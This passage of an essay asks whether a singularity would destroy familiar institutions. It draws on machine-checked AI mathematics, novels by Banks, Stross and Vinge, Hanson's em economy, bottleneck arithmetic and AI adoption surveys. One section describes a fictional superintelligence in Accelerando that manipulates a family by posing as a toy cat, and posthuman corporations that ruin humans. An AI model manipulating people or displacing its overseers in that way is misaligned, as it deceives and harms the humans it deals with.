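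Lorrey's horizon recedes only for people who keep up with change. For someone whose mind stayed the same, it might come closer every year, and that person would be unable to understand an event that others passed through without noticing. Sullivan noted that progress is most bewildering to an observer who stands still, and he saw no good reason why the people causing it should be unable to follow it.

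The incomprehensibility criterion deals with this by using unaugmented humans as its observers, but it leaves open which humans, how much time they have and what help they can use. Sullivan counted paper as an important cognitive enhancement, and he suspected that even with plenty of it, engineers might be unable to design a modern chip without the help of earlier chips. If paper is allowed, it is unclear why a machine tutor should not be. It also matters whether the observers are average adults or the ablest specialists, and whether they remember the old world or grew up in the new one. An average adult with one free afternoon and no help would find most countries' tax law incomprehensible, while a team of specialists with a lifetime to spend and any tool that doesn't require brain surgery might understand almost anything.

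### Mathematics that people can check but not yet follow

Mathematicians recently faced a small version of this problem. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model wrote most of the material. Many results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, put the number of main results with such proofs at 300 in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). That fits the share of about 42 per cent in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

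Lee wrote that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable. Sutherland worried most about the proofs that Lean had not checked. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. It withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

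Experts could still tell that some of the claims were important. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would have won a human "an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported. The Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics. So mathematicians could understand what a theorem stated and why it mattered well before they could follow the argument for it.

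The same model had produced a 166-page proof in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it "is not written for humans", though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. This suggests that they learned so little at least partly because the proof was badly written. Human referees can also take years to review a long technical paper. So although the episode is good evidence that nobody had explained the proof yet, it is much weaker evidence that the proof was impossible to explain.

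The computer also checks only the formal version of a proof, which can differ from the original argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct form is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factors in its Lean version, which passed the check even though the original argument was wrong.

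Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. To bound the derivatives of one function, the written paper uses four more derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker statement. The researchers did not claim the written proof was wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader could therefore be right to believe the theorem but mistaken about why the computer accepted it.

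In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that "correctness is not comprehension". They say that a proof which a machine has verified but nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, yes or no, and doesn't really function as a proof. Mathematicians value proofs largely for techniques they can use elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton also question how far people can trust the machine's verdict. Someone still has to check that the definitions in the code express the original problem, and flaws discovered this year in the proof checker Lean let through false results, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Their essay is a polemic, and it goes too far in treating an unreadable proof as useless, since a mathematician who learns that a conjecture is true can at least stop looking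 for counterexamples. But they are right that a person can have good grounds for accepting a result while understanding almost nothing about why it holds.

So far mathematicians have responded through familiar institutions. Fields medallists published an open letter, and leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. OpenAI has also claimed a result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The Hindustan Times reported that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced it is correct. They will have to follow the argument themselves or rely on someone else, possibly a machine, to check it. Mathematics is unusually well suited to machine checking. If a legislature received a budget too complicated for its members to follow, they could not check it with a program like Lean, which checks proofs,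 because nobody has written down in code what makes a budget correct.

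## Imagined futures with abundance or posthuman minds and familiar institutions

A few writers have described futures with great wealth or posthuman minds in enough detail for a reader to check which institutions are left. Several of the best-known futures have lost either human institutions or human understanding and kept the other. Such futures should be hard to describe if the two must disappear together, though an invented world cannot show what will actually happen.

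### The present with better goods

The journalist Annalee Newitz complained in 2010 that many people who look forward to a singularity are picturing the society they already live in, with nicer things. In io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, an essay now on Gizmodo, Newitz recalled an enthusiast who claimed that potato chips would bring sublime ecstasy after the singularity, because people's heightened senses could focus entirely on the chip. Newitz thought this man had failed to imagine how technology might change society, and replied that "the future isn't the present on steroids". Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010) summed up Newitz's objection to the vision as that it was "insufficiently weird".

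The complaint also applies to better-known forecasters. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects this century to bring about 20,000 years of progress and an end to poverty and disease, and he has also promised that people will be funnier and better at music. After that much progress, one might expect people to want things that nobody has thought of yet.

Newitz mainly argued that powerful technologies create unforeseen problems and change what people want. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, and then bacteria evolved resistance to it. Boing Boing added the example of record companies, which correctly expected that every home would have a machine for reading optical discs and that people would buy their music again on CD. The companies assumed that progress would stop once it had helped them, so they did not expect the technology to keep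 improving until people could copy those discs and share the music online.

This is a good reason to distrust a forecast in which only the goods change. It is weaker support for the claim in the essay's title, since superhuman machines could arrive and cause terrible problems. *A futurist post* (2010) quotes a May 2010 io9 primer that defined the singularity as the moment when a civilisation's rules and technologies become "incomprehensible to previous generations". By that definition, the man with the potato chips was not describing a singularity.

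### Abundance without money

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined changes to much more than material goods. His novels about the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread thinly through the galaxy, are probably the best-known fictional example of post-scarcity. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explained that machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, and human work is indistinguishable from a hobby. The Culture has no money, and *POP culture* records one of its sayings, that money is a sign of poverty. Since nothing material is scarce and possessions have only sentimental value, people have little reason to steal.

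The Culture has no laws either, only manners. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again.

Banks also explained why states and corporations had lost their power. An army can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a ship or a space habitat is nearly self-sufficient and may be able to leave. The rulers could destroy it, but they would then lose whatever it produced and might create more rebels. Banks assumed that rulers had won this struggle before, but that the rebels needed to win only once. One can doubt this, because whoever controls a habitat's air supply has a power over its residents that no king ever had. Still, this is an ordinary political argument, so people today can understand why the state disappears in this future and can dispute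 the reasons.

Some institutions remain. Most people live in loose extended families, in shared houses or groups of houses. Any citizen can call a referendum on any issue, and everyone affected has one vote, whether human or machine. The machine that runs the habitat usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. The most powerful machines, called Minds, run the starships without human help. Banks put the status of humans on board "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". If the passengers want a detour to watch a supernova, even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen. People can still vote, but how much influence their votes have depends on how often the Minds do more than pretend to listen.

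Most of what readers cannot follow about the Culture is how its Minds think. Readers do get explanations of its society. For example, people in the Culture can change sex over about a year, so if society treated one sex better, more and more people would choose it, and the imbalance would put pressure on society to treat the sexes equally. Readers also know roughly what the Minds want, because their designers make them want to live, to experience things and to understand. A defender of the incomprehensibility criterion could say that readers understand the Culture only as a cat understands its house, knowing where the food is but nothing about the mortgage. That is a reasonable description of how humans relate to a Mind's thoughts, but it does not fit the society, which is explained to readers in ways that a house is never explained to a cat.

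### Copied minds that still pay rent

Robin Hanson (2016) kept most of the institutions that Banks removed. In *The Age of Em*, he imagined that engineers could scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He called the result an em, short for emulation. An em thinks like the person scanned, but its owner can make as many copies as there are computers to run them, and can run each one faster or slower. A typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so it lives through a year in about nine hours. The book is a forecast rather than a novel, and it uses standard economics and social science to work out what would follow if ems were cheap.

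Most importantly, Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. An employer who needs a good lawyer can copy an excellent one for the price of the hardware, so no lawyer can charge much more than that. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) objected that this estimate does not distinguish wages slightly above subsistence from wages well above it. If it costs an em 100 a day to exist, a wage 50 per cent above subsistence leaves 50 to spend or save, while a wage 1 per cent above it leaves only 1. Ems are poor in this sense, but they need not feel hunger or pain, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds.

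In Hanson's account, ems work for firms that are larger and better managed than today's. They pay rent on the hardware that runs them, and they have courts, cities, marriage and wars. Most wages go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. This bears on the claim that contracts, votes and punishment work only among separate and countable persons. Contracts work well because a clan can accept liability for its members, and because the ems' archived copies help courts establish what somebody knew or intended. Voting is harder, because one vote per em works badly. Hanson suggested weighting votes by em speed, but this would require intrusive monitoring. Efficient em courts might also use prison less.

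Some em customs have no human equivalent but are still easy to explain. If one em wants to convince another without revealing a secret, they can put short-lived copies of themselves into a sealed computer, which Hanson called a safe. One copy tells the other everything, and the computer outputs only a yes or no. The second em learns whether it would agree if it knew the facts, without learning them.

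Ordinary humans have little to do in this world. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said all humans would quickly have to retire but would collectively be rich and getting richer. A critique on the economics site Econlib pointed out that only about 2 per cent of the book is about biological humans. It also said the book describes them in alarming language, as "sidelined" people with no wages, even though its scenario gives them immense prosperity.

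The em world is comprehensible largely because of two assumptions Hanson made. The first is that brains would remain so poorly understood that engineers could copy ems but make only a limited set of small changes to them. In Vinge's terms, such ems are weakly superhuman. Bayesian Investor noted that a small change to this assumption might be enough to produce superhuman minds, and that the resulting scenario would be harder to analyse. The second assumption is that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which looks doubtful now that a model that does not copy anyone's brain has written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. So the book supports the view that copied human minds could keep wages and firms, but it provides almost no evidence about minds that differ from ours in kind.

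### Markets that humans cannot join

Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando* follows three generations of one family through a singularity. Economic competition never stops, and it ruins the humans. In the novel, international business law and brain-like computing combine to produce self-aware corporations, which displace humans as the dominant species. A consortium of energy brokers takes the planet Mercury apart. Posthuman minds in the inner Solar System later run a system called Economics 2.0, in which ordinary humans cannot compete. A group of travellers returns from another star to find themselves bankrupt, and bailiffs come to repossess two of them.

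Economics 2.0 still has debts and debt collectors. But Marszalski observes in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that people have always understood an economy as a social activity meant first to meet the needs of biological human beings. If that purpose is essential to an economy, the markets of the inner system have survived only in form. The humans have moved to floating cities on Saturn, where they hold an election about whether to flee. The election still matters to the voters, but it gives them no say over what happens nearer the Sun.

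Scarcity also persists in the novel despite abundance. The travellers visit a gigantic alien computer built from dismantled planets. They learn that matter and bandwidth, the capacity to send information, are scarce there, and that the inhabitants use captured minds as currency. One traveller thinks there is "nothing fundamentally incomprehensible about it". But the builders have gone, so she is looking at scavengers and stray corporations. According to a review at Fourmilab, even greatly enhanced humans perceive the novel's later events only dimly.

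Readers disagree about how bad this future is. The forum post *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* treats the novel as a detailed version of a world that some people hope for, where a balance of power keeps something like a regular economy running. The post describes such a world as unlikely. Stross has called humanity's situation in the book dire, since most people die and the posthumans later resurrect them in mutilated form, all of which can happen while a regular economy keeps running.

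Vinge also kept trade in his fiction, but he put the superhuman minds elsewhere. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physical conditions limit how intelligent anything can become in each part of the galaxy. The godlike Powers live in an outer region called the Transcend, and most of the story takes place below it, in the Beyond and the slower regions. In the debate between Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan described how the upper Beyond sells the lower Beyond goods that it understands but cannot make, in exchange for art and raw materials. He compared this to trade between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. In Vinge's earlier novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people are in suspended animation when a possible singularity occurs. They emerge to find an empty Earth and never learn for certain where everyone went.

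### Merged minds and a modest rise in output

In Sullivan's example, human selves dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while national output rises only modestly, which is almost the reverse of the Culture. He reached this idea by asking what direct links between brains would add to a modern economy. Firms already combine thousands of minds and discard the parts they no longer need, and the chief executive bases decisions on far more thinking than one person could do. He compared the market to the Great Link in *Star Trek*, an ocean of shape-changing creatures who share their thoughts.

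Sullivan told Finney and colleagues that direct links would make training cheaper and make it easier to find the right thinker for a task. They might also make people more honest by leaving them less self-interest to protect. These changes would transform life for individuals, but for firms they would only be gains in efficiency. If a company's merged designers produced 3 per cent more than they had separately, the national accounts would record the increase but not whether the designers still existed.

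The example has a weakness that Sullivan did not discuss. Much of national output consists of things that households buy, such as meals, haircuts and housing. If human selves had dissolved, it is unclear who would still buy these things, and the economist would surely notice if those purchases stopped. The figures could stay nearly the same only if the merged minds kept buying roughly what people buy now, or if they merged for work and separated afterward. Firms and prices could plausibly survive the change, but households and wages probably could not.

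The Culture is still a useful contrast, because an economist would have nothing to measure there, yet novelists have no trouble writing about it.

### Comparing the cases

| Future | Abundance | Posthuman minds | Familiar institutions | Comprehensible to us | Who controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture | Yes, for everyone | Yes, far beyond human | Families and voting, but no money, wages or laws | Daily life and aims, but not the Minds' thinking | Mostly the Minds, with referenda |
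| The em economy | For retired humans; ems earn little | Copied and fast, but human in kind | Nearly all, including wages, firms and rents | Yes | Ems, through clans, firms and cities |
| Inner system in *Accelerando* | Enormous resources, but not for humans | Yes, far beyond human | Corporations and debts | Only dimly | Posthumans and self-aware corporations |
| Vinge's Beyond | Rich in places | Few; the Powers live elsewhere | Trade and firms | Yes | Many civilisations, unless a Power interferes |
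| Vinge's Transcend | Presumably | Yes, far beyond human | None that outsiders can recognise | No | The Powers |
| Sullivan's merged minds | Slightly more than now | Yes | Firms and prices | Total output, but not the inner life | Not specified |

These futures include every combination of keeping or losing familiar institutions and being easy or hard for humans to understand. The em economy keeps its institutions and is understandable, while the Transcend is neither familiar nor understandable. The Culture has lost most economic and legal institutions but remains fairly easy to understand, and the inner system in *Accelerando* still has corporations and debts that humans can barely follow. Abundance does not determine whether money survives, since the Culture and the retired humans of the em world are both rich, but only the Culture has given up money. A great gap in intelligence does not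 determine who benefits either, since minds far beyond human ability look after people in the Culture and ruin them in *Accelerando*. The cases are less informative about the effect of posthuman minds themselves, because every one of these futures has them somewhere.

The incomprehensibility criterion for a singularity excludes the em economy and the Beyond but admits the Transcend. It probably also admits the inner system of *Accelerando*, although a visitor from today could go bankrupt there. Sullivan's merged minds qualify if understanding a life requires being able to imagine it, but not if predicting the economic figures is enough. The same visitor would find no employer, court or bank in the Culture, yet it qualifies only if understanding a society requires following the thoughts of its cleverest members. The criterion therefore does not rule out futures with landlords and companies,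 and anyone who wants to exclude them would have to add that condition to the definition.

### Why the surviving examples are a biased sample

All these futures had to be comprehensible enough to write about, and their authors sometimes show how they managed it. Banks mentioned that countless other species had withdrawn from the galaxy or left the normal universe for "lives even less comprehensible". He also set the stories in what he called a "classical", probably temporary, period of the Culture's history. In other periods, people had spent much of their lives in cyberspace or had altered their children into new sub-species. So he chose the people and centuries from his invented history that readers would find easiest to follow.

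Stross tells much of his story through one family and their robotic pet cat, Aineko. The cat is really a superintelligence, and it has learned that people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a furry toy. A reader who finds the cat easy to understand has been fooled as the family was. Hanson did not need characters, but he chose his assumptions so that standard social science would apply to his world.

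This means that the number of stories with recognisable families and markets is almost no evidence of how likely such futures are. If 95 out of every 100 possible futures with superhuman minds were incomprehensible to us, nearly all the detailed stories would be about the other five, and those stories might look much the same as if only five were incomprehensible.

A single coherent story can still cast doubt on a claim that something is impossible. For example, a story in which copied minds earn wages casts doubt on the claim that copying minds must put an end to wages. But a story may look coherent only because its author left out the difficult parts. Banks said that the Culture's formation had been much more troubled than its later calm would suggest, and he did not tell that story. He also joked that his humanoids seem to have "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry".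 Courts and police exist largely because people have those faults, so the Culture may show only that very good-natured people could do without courts and police. The em forecast is easier to test in this respect, because a reader who doubts that wages would survive can find the assumption that brains cannot be altered, change it, and work out how the rest of the forecast would change.

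## Why institutions might slow and absorb the change

Most of those imagined futures begin after the transition. Max More, a philosopher who also commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, was more interested in the transition itself. He thought a superintelligence would have to work through existing companies, markets and organisations, which would slow it down so much that the change would not deserve to be called a singularity.

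### More's surge

More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive one day. But he questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

He argued against the quick jump by pointing out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make themselves much smarter. A machine that thought faster than one researcher would have an advantage, but a community of researchers can also save time by dividing up the work. The machine would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. This comparison slightly understates the machine's advantage, because a company that owns a good research program can run ten thousand copies of it and edit its code, which isn't possible with a human researcher.

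To change things drastically, More argued, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, corporations and other machines. It would speed up the organisations it dealt with only by a fraction, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He cited computers as a precedent. Companies had used them for decades, but productivity gains had become visible only in the few years before he wrote, as companies redesigned their work around the machines. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity."

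More's argument against what Bostrom called Verticality was about the pace of change, and he said little about what firms or governments would look like after the surge. Forty years of rapid but continuous change could still end wage labour. The need for cooperation also protects some institutions better than others. A superintelligence that had to buy electricity and hire builders would have a use for money and contracts, but it is less clear why it would need an elected parliament. More also allowed that physical changes might happen faster if advanced robots and nanotechnology came before superintelligence.

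In the same discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that adding "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x². It becomes infinite after one unit of time. If we subtract a small resistance from the growth rate, say x³/1000, x never becomes infinite, because its growth slows towards zero as it approaches 1,000. But it still passes 500 at almost exactly the time when it would have become infinite without the resistance. Friction can therefore prevent a mathematical singularity without much delaying a 500-fold increase.

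How much institutions would slow a superintelligence depends on how much of the world it needs. Anders Sandberg asked in 1998 how large a group must be to go on developing technology indefinitely alone. New technology requires specialists in so many fields that a small group that pulled ahead would soon have to hire outsiders. Sandberg guessed that the minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. If a superintelligence needs the whole world economy, wrecking the markets would cut off its own supplies. If a few million robots would be enough, it could manage without most of today's institutions.

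### How a few slow steps hold up a fast project

A short formula captures much of More's argument. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and machines make the thinking s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The thinking now takes p/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

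A hypothetical new medicine takes ten years to develop, with six years spent on thinking and four on growing cells, treating patients and waiting for a regulator's approval. If machines make the thinking 1,000 times faster, the six years shrink to about two days, but the other four years remain. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.0006), or about 2.5 times, and instant thinking would save only another two days.

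Hanson argued that if calculations suddenly took less time, output would jump once, but this would not by itself make the economy grow faster afterwards.

The formula describes a single project, but abundant thinking would also let people run more projects at once. A company could start developing a thousand medicines together. Each would still take four years, but all thousand applications would then reach the regulator in the same month. An agency with staff for fifty applications a year would need two decades to review them, so a process that had worked as a check on each medicine could break down under the volume.

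### Removing the slow steps

One reply to More is that the slow share need not stay at 40 per cent, since clever machines would presumably work on the slow steps too. Robots could shorten the laboratory work by doing it day and night. A good enough simulation of the human body would let the company skip many of the experiments. A government could replace the regulator's committee with a program that reads the whole application in a minute.

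If machines also took over nine-tenths of the slow work and did it 1,000 times faster, only 4 per cent of the original project would still go at the old pace. The speed-up would be 1/(0.04 + 0.00096), or about 24, and the medicine would take five months instead of ten years.

| Share of the project that stays slow | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | If the rest goes 1,000 times faster | If the rest takes no time |
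|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4% | 7.4 | 24 | 25 |
| 0.4% | 9.7 | 200 | 250 |

If 40 per cent of the work stays slow, machines that think a million times faster than people will finish the whole job only slightly sooner than machines that think ten times faster. Beyond a tenfold speedup, extra intelligence helps mainly by shrinking the slow share.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that people might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. If those robots could then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories, they could build more robots, along with chip factories and data centres. That would remove much of the physical delay that More was counting on. It would also mean that a self-sufficient group, whose size Sandberg asked about, could be fairly small.

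Some delays would be harder to remove. Finding out whether a drug protects people for five years takes five years, unless machines discover an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Other delays are deliberate. A planning law might give the public two months to object to a new power station, so that people have time to read the plans and organise. Only a change in the law can shorten that period, however intelligent machines become.

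Institutions slow change for as long as they keep the power to make others wait. The bottleneck argument is therefore partly circular as evidence that institutions will survive, because it assumes that regulators and planning authorities will still have their powers when superhuman machines arrive. A country might also give up its waiting periods voluntarily if a rival had abolished its own and was approving power stations in a week.

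### Whether the change would feel manageable

Altman published his essay in June 2025, and most of it is about people's ability to adjust. He opened by saying that humanity was already past the "event horizon", an unclear term, and that the world was so far less strange than one might expect. He predicted that people in the 2030s would probably still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also predicted superintelligence, abundant energy and the disappearance of whole classes of jobs.

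Altman reconciled these predictions by arguing that people get used to things. People who are amazed that a machine can write a good paragraph soon ask when it will write a good novel. He expected society to change its social contract, the broad terms on which people live together and share what they produce, through gradual reforms that would not look revolutionary individually but would add up to something big after a few decades. He admitted that this is hard to imagine in advance, but thought living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

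Altman supported this by observing that an exponential curve looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, from any point on it. This is true of the curve, but it doesn't show that people can cope equally well at every point. If technology doubles its abilities every year, the tenth year after this one brings about a thousand times as much change as this one. That would feel the same only to people whose ability to absorb change had also grown a thousandfold. In Altman's favour, people rarely have to absorb all of the change. They can use electric light, for example, without learning how a power station works.

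Sam Altman predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that this was a very low bar for continuity, since people did everything on Altman's list in 1000 BCE and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. He thought the prediction amounted to little more than a claim that people would be alive in the 2030s, which he hoped was true.

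Mowshowitz is right about this, because nearly everything on Altman's list is older than wages, courts and states and so could outlast them all. A family could swim in a lake in 2035 under any kind of government or none. But Altman did not claim that present institutions would survive. If the social contract changes a little every year for decades, it may end up as different from the present one as the child in Vinge's analogy is from the embryo. Altman's essay is better evidence that people would cope with losing their institutions than that they would keep them.

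Mowshowitz also doubted that people can adapt to almost anything, since they cannot adapt to something that kills them or takes away the resources they need to live or compete. He disputed Altman's main example too, arguing that people are busy and have found ways to ignore most of present AI rather than getting used to it. If that is true, a change could feel manageable even to people who had not adapted to it.

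Altman also cited as a precedent the way people found new work after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz answered that earlier tools left humans as the most capable agents, whereas a superhuman AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones. He compared the coming decades to the recent history of chess. For a short time after computers overtook the best players, a human and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. He also worried about the social contract. He thought a very rich society would probably treat its less fortunate members well, but that nothing would force its elite to do so.

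Altman also had reasons to sound reassuring. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and read the essay as an answer to growing public anxiety about AI. Pethokoukis was still sympathetic to the gentle view, because important technologies have often taken a long time to raise productivity. Apart from heavy investment and chief executives' statements, he saw no sign of a rapid transformation in economic data, business adoption or financial markets.

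### How quickly firms have taken up AI

The US Census Bureau now has more than a year of further evidence. Every two weeks it asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It then widened the question to any business function, so earlier and later answers are not comparable.

About 18 per cent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 19.8 per cent in early May. It had reached 24.6 per cent by mid-October, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

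The next reading, for late October, was 24.2 per cent, but the question had changed again. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the survey now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence". The share answering that they did not know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, although IBTimes UK noted that nobody had shown that the new name caused the rise. The roughly one-quarter of American firms that now report using it are referring to things like customer-service chatbots.

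AI use varies widely with firm size. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30 per cent in February to around 40 per cent in October. Among firms with fewer than five employees it was 23 per cent. Because big firms employ so many people, the 18 per cent of firms using AI at the turn of the year accounted for 32 per cent of employment, according to the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Most of the firms using AI did so in only a few parts of the business.

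Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with an index from the payments company Ramp, which counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. By that measure, 55.9 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's records were adopters in September.

Organisations can also use AI without earning more from it. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among those at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said they were scaling up AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps of work by themselves, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally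 more productive, but 37 per cent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before.

These are people's own estimates, and people can easily overrate a tool they enjoy using. But a larger survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries points the same way. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years.

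### More code, but not many more programs

A study of software developers suggests that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved bundles of changes to a program. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases.

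The gains were even smaller by the time they reached users. The number of new apps generally rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as checking the code. The model's elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra checking, while above one, plenty of code can largely replace checking. The researchers estimated the elasticity at 0.25, which means code is a poor substitute for human attention.

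Suppose that, at some stage, 1 per cent more code initially yields 0.6 per cent more output. If AI then supplied unlimited code while human effort stayed fixed, output in the model could rise by a factor of at most (1 − 0.6)^(−1/3), or about 1.36. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead, the limit would be 2.5, and the model's equation would have the same form as the bottleneck formula. On these estimates, the human steps limit software output even more than the medicine example suggests, though developers could raise the limit by spending less time typing and more time checking.

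The same model also supports the reply to More. It caps the gain only while some later stage still needs a person to review AI output.

### Why slow adoption does not settle the matter

Someone who believes that institutions will absorb even superhuman machines would expect slow and uneven adoption in 2026, and so would someone who believes they will absorb AI only until it can work without human checking. If both had given figures like these a 90 per cent chance, the figures give a neutral observer no reason to move towards either view. The figures count much more heavily against the view, held by quite a few people, that the AI of 2025 would transform most businesses within a year. In last year's McKinsey survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce was about double the share who now report that it did.

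Adoption surveys are also based on the assumption that AI changes the economy when existing firms decide to use it. But a superhuman system might work mainly inside a few companies, or help start new companies that replace existing ones. The results of a survey that counts a bakery and a chip designer equally would barely change if twenty companies handed all their important decisions to such systems.

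Mowshowitz went further, writing that the absence of a singularity so far is no evidence of how disruptive one would be. This seems slightly too strong. If superhuman systems arrive through many small improvements, the first part of the transition will probably look much like the present, and firms and regulators will have had some practice, though only with machines that still depended on them.

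A more useful measure might be how many stages of work still need a person. Demirer and colleagues divide software production into six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests (changes submitted for review), projects and releases. The autocomplete tools that GitHub introduced in 2022 helped only with lines of code. By 2025, autonomous agents could produce work at each of the first four stages, although people usually still had to review it. The researchers classify projects and releases as still entirely human work.

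## Whether the industrial revolution already met the definition

A technology can spread slowly and still change society enormously. Steam engines did little except pump water for most of the eighteenth century, but by 1918 factories, railways and telegraphs had remade life across much of the world. If a singularity is a change that earlier people could not have understood and that overturned their institutions, the industrial revolution may have been one.

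The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) claimed in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the singularity has already happened. He wrote that people call it "the industrial revolution" or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. (In physics, an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it, so the title means that the singularity is in our past.) He listed the features that people expect of a singularity and said that this period had all of them. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to forecast. Life changed on a vast and disorienting scale, old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines.

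Shalizi also thought the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies were counterparts to the inhuman minds expected from a singularity, because they are already huge systems that process information and control what happens. He wrote that they expand without pause and treat people "like straw dogs", including the people whose minds and bodies make them up. (Straw dogs were offerings that people honoured during ancient Chinese rituals and then threw away.) But he added that these systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

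Shalizi called the idea that the industrial revolution was the singularity a semi-crank pet notion, and his post is closer to a checklist than an argument. Still, the idea is hard to dismiss under most definitions based on the singularity's effects. By 1918 industry had irreversibly transformed human life, as Kurzweil's definition requires, and human affairs as people knew them in 1700 had not continued, to use Ulam's phrase. The case is much weaker under definitions based on the singularity's cause, because Shalizi denied that the systems he described had intelligence of the ordinary kind.

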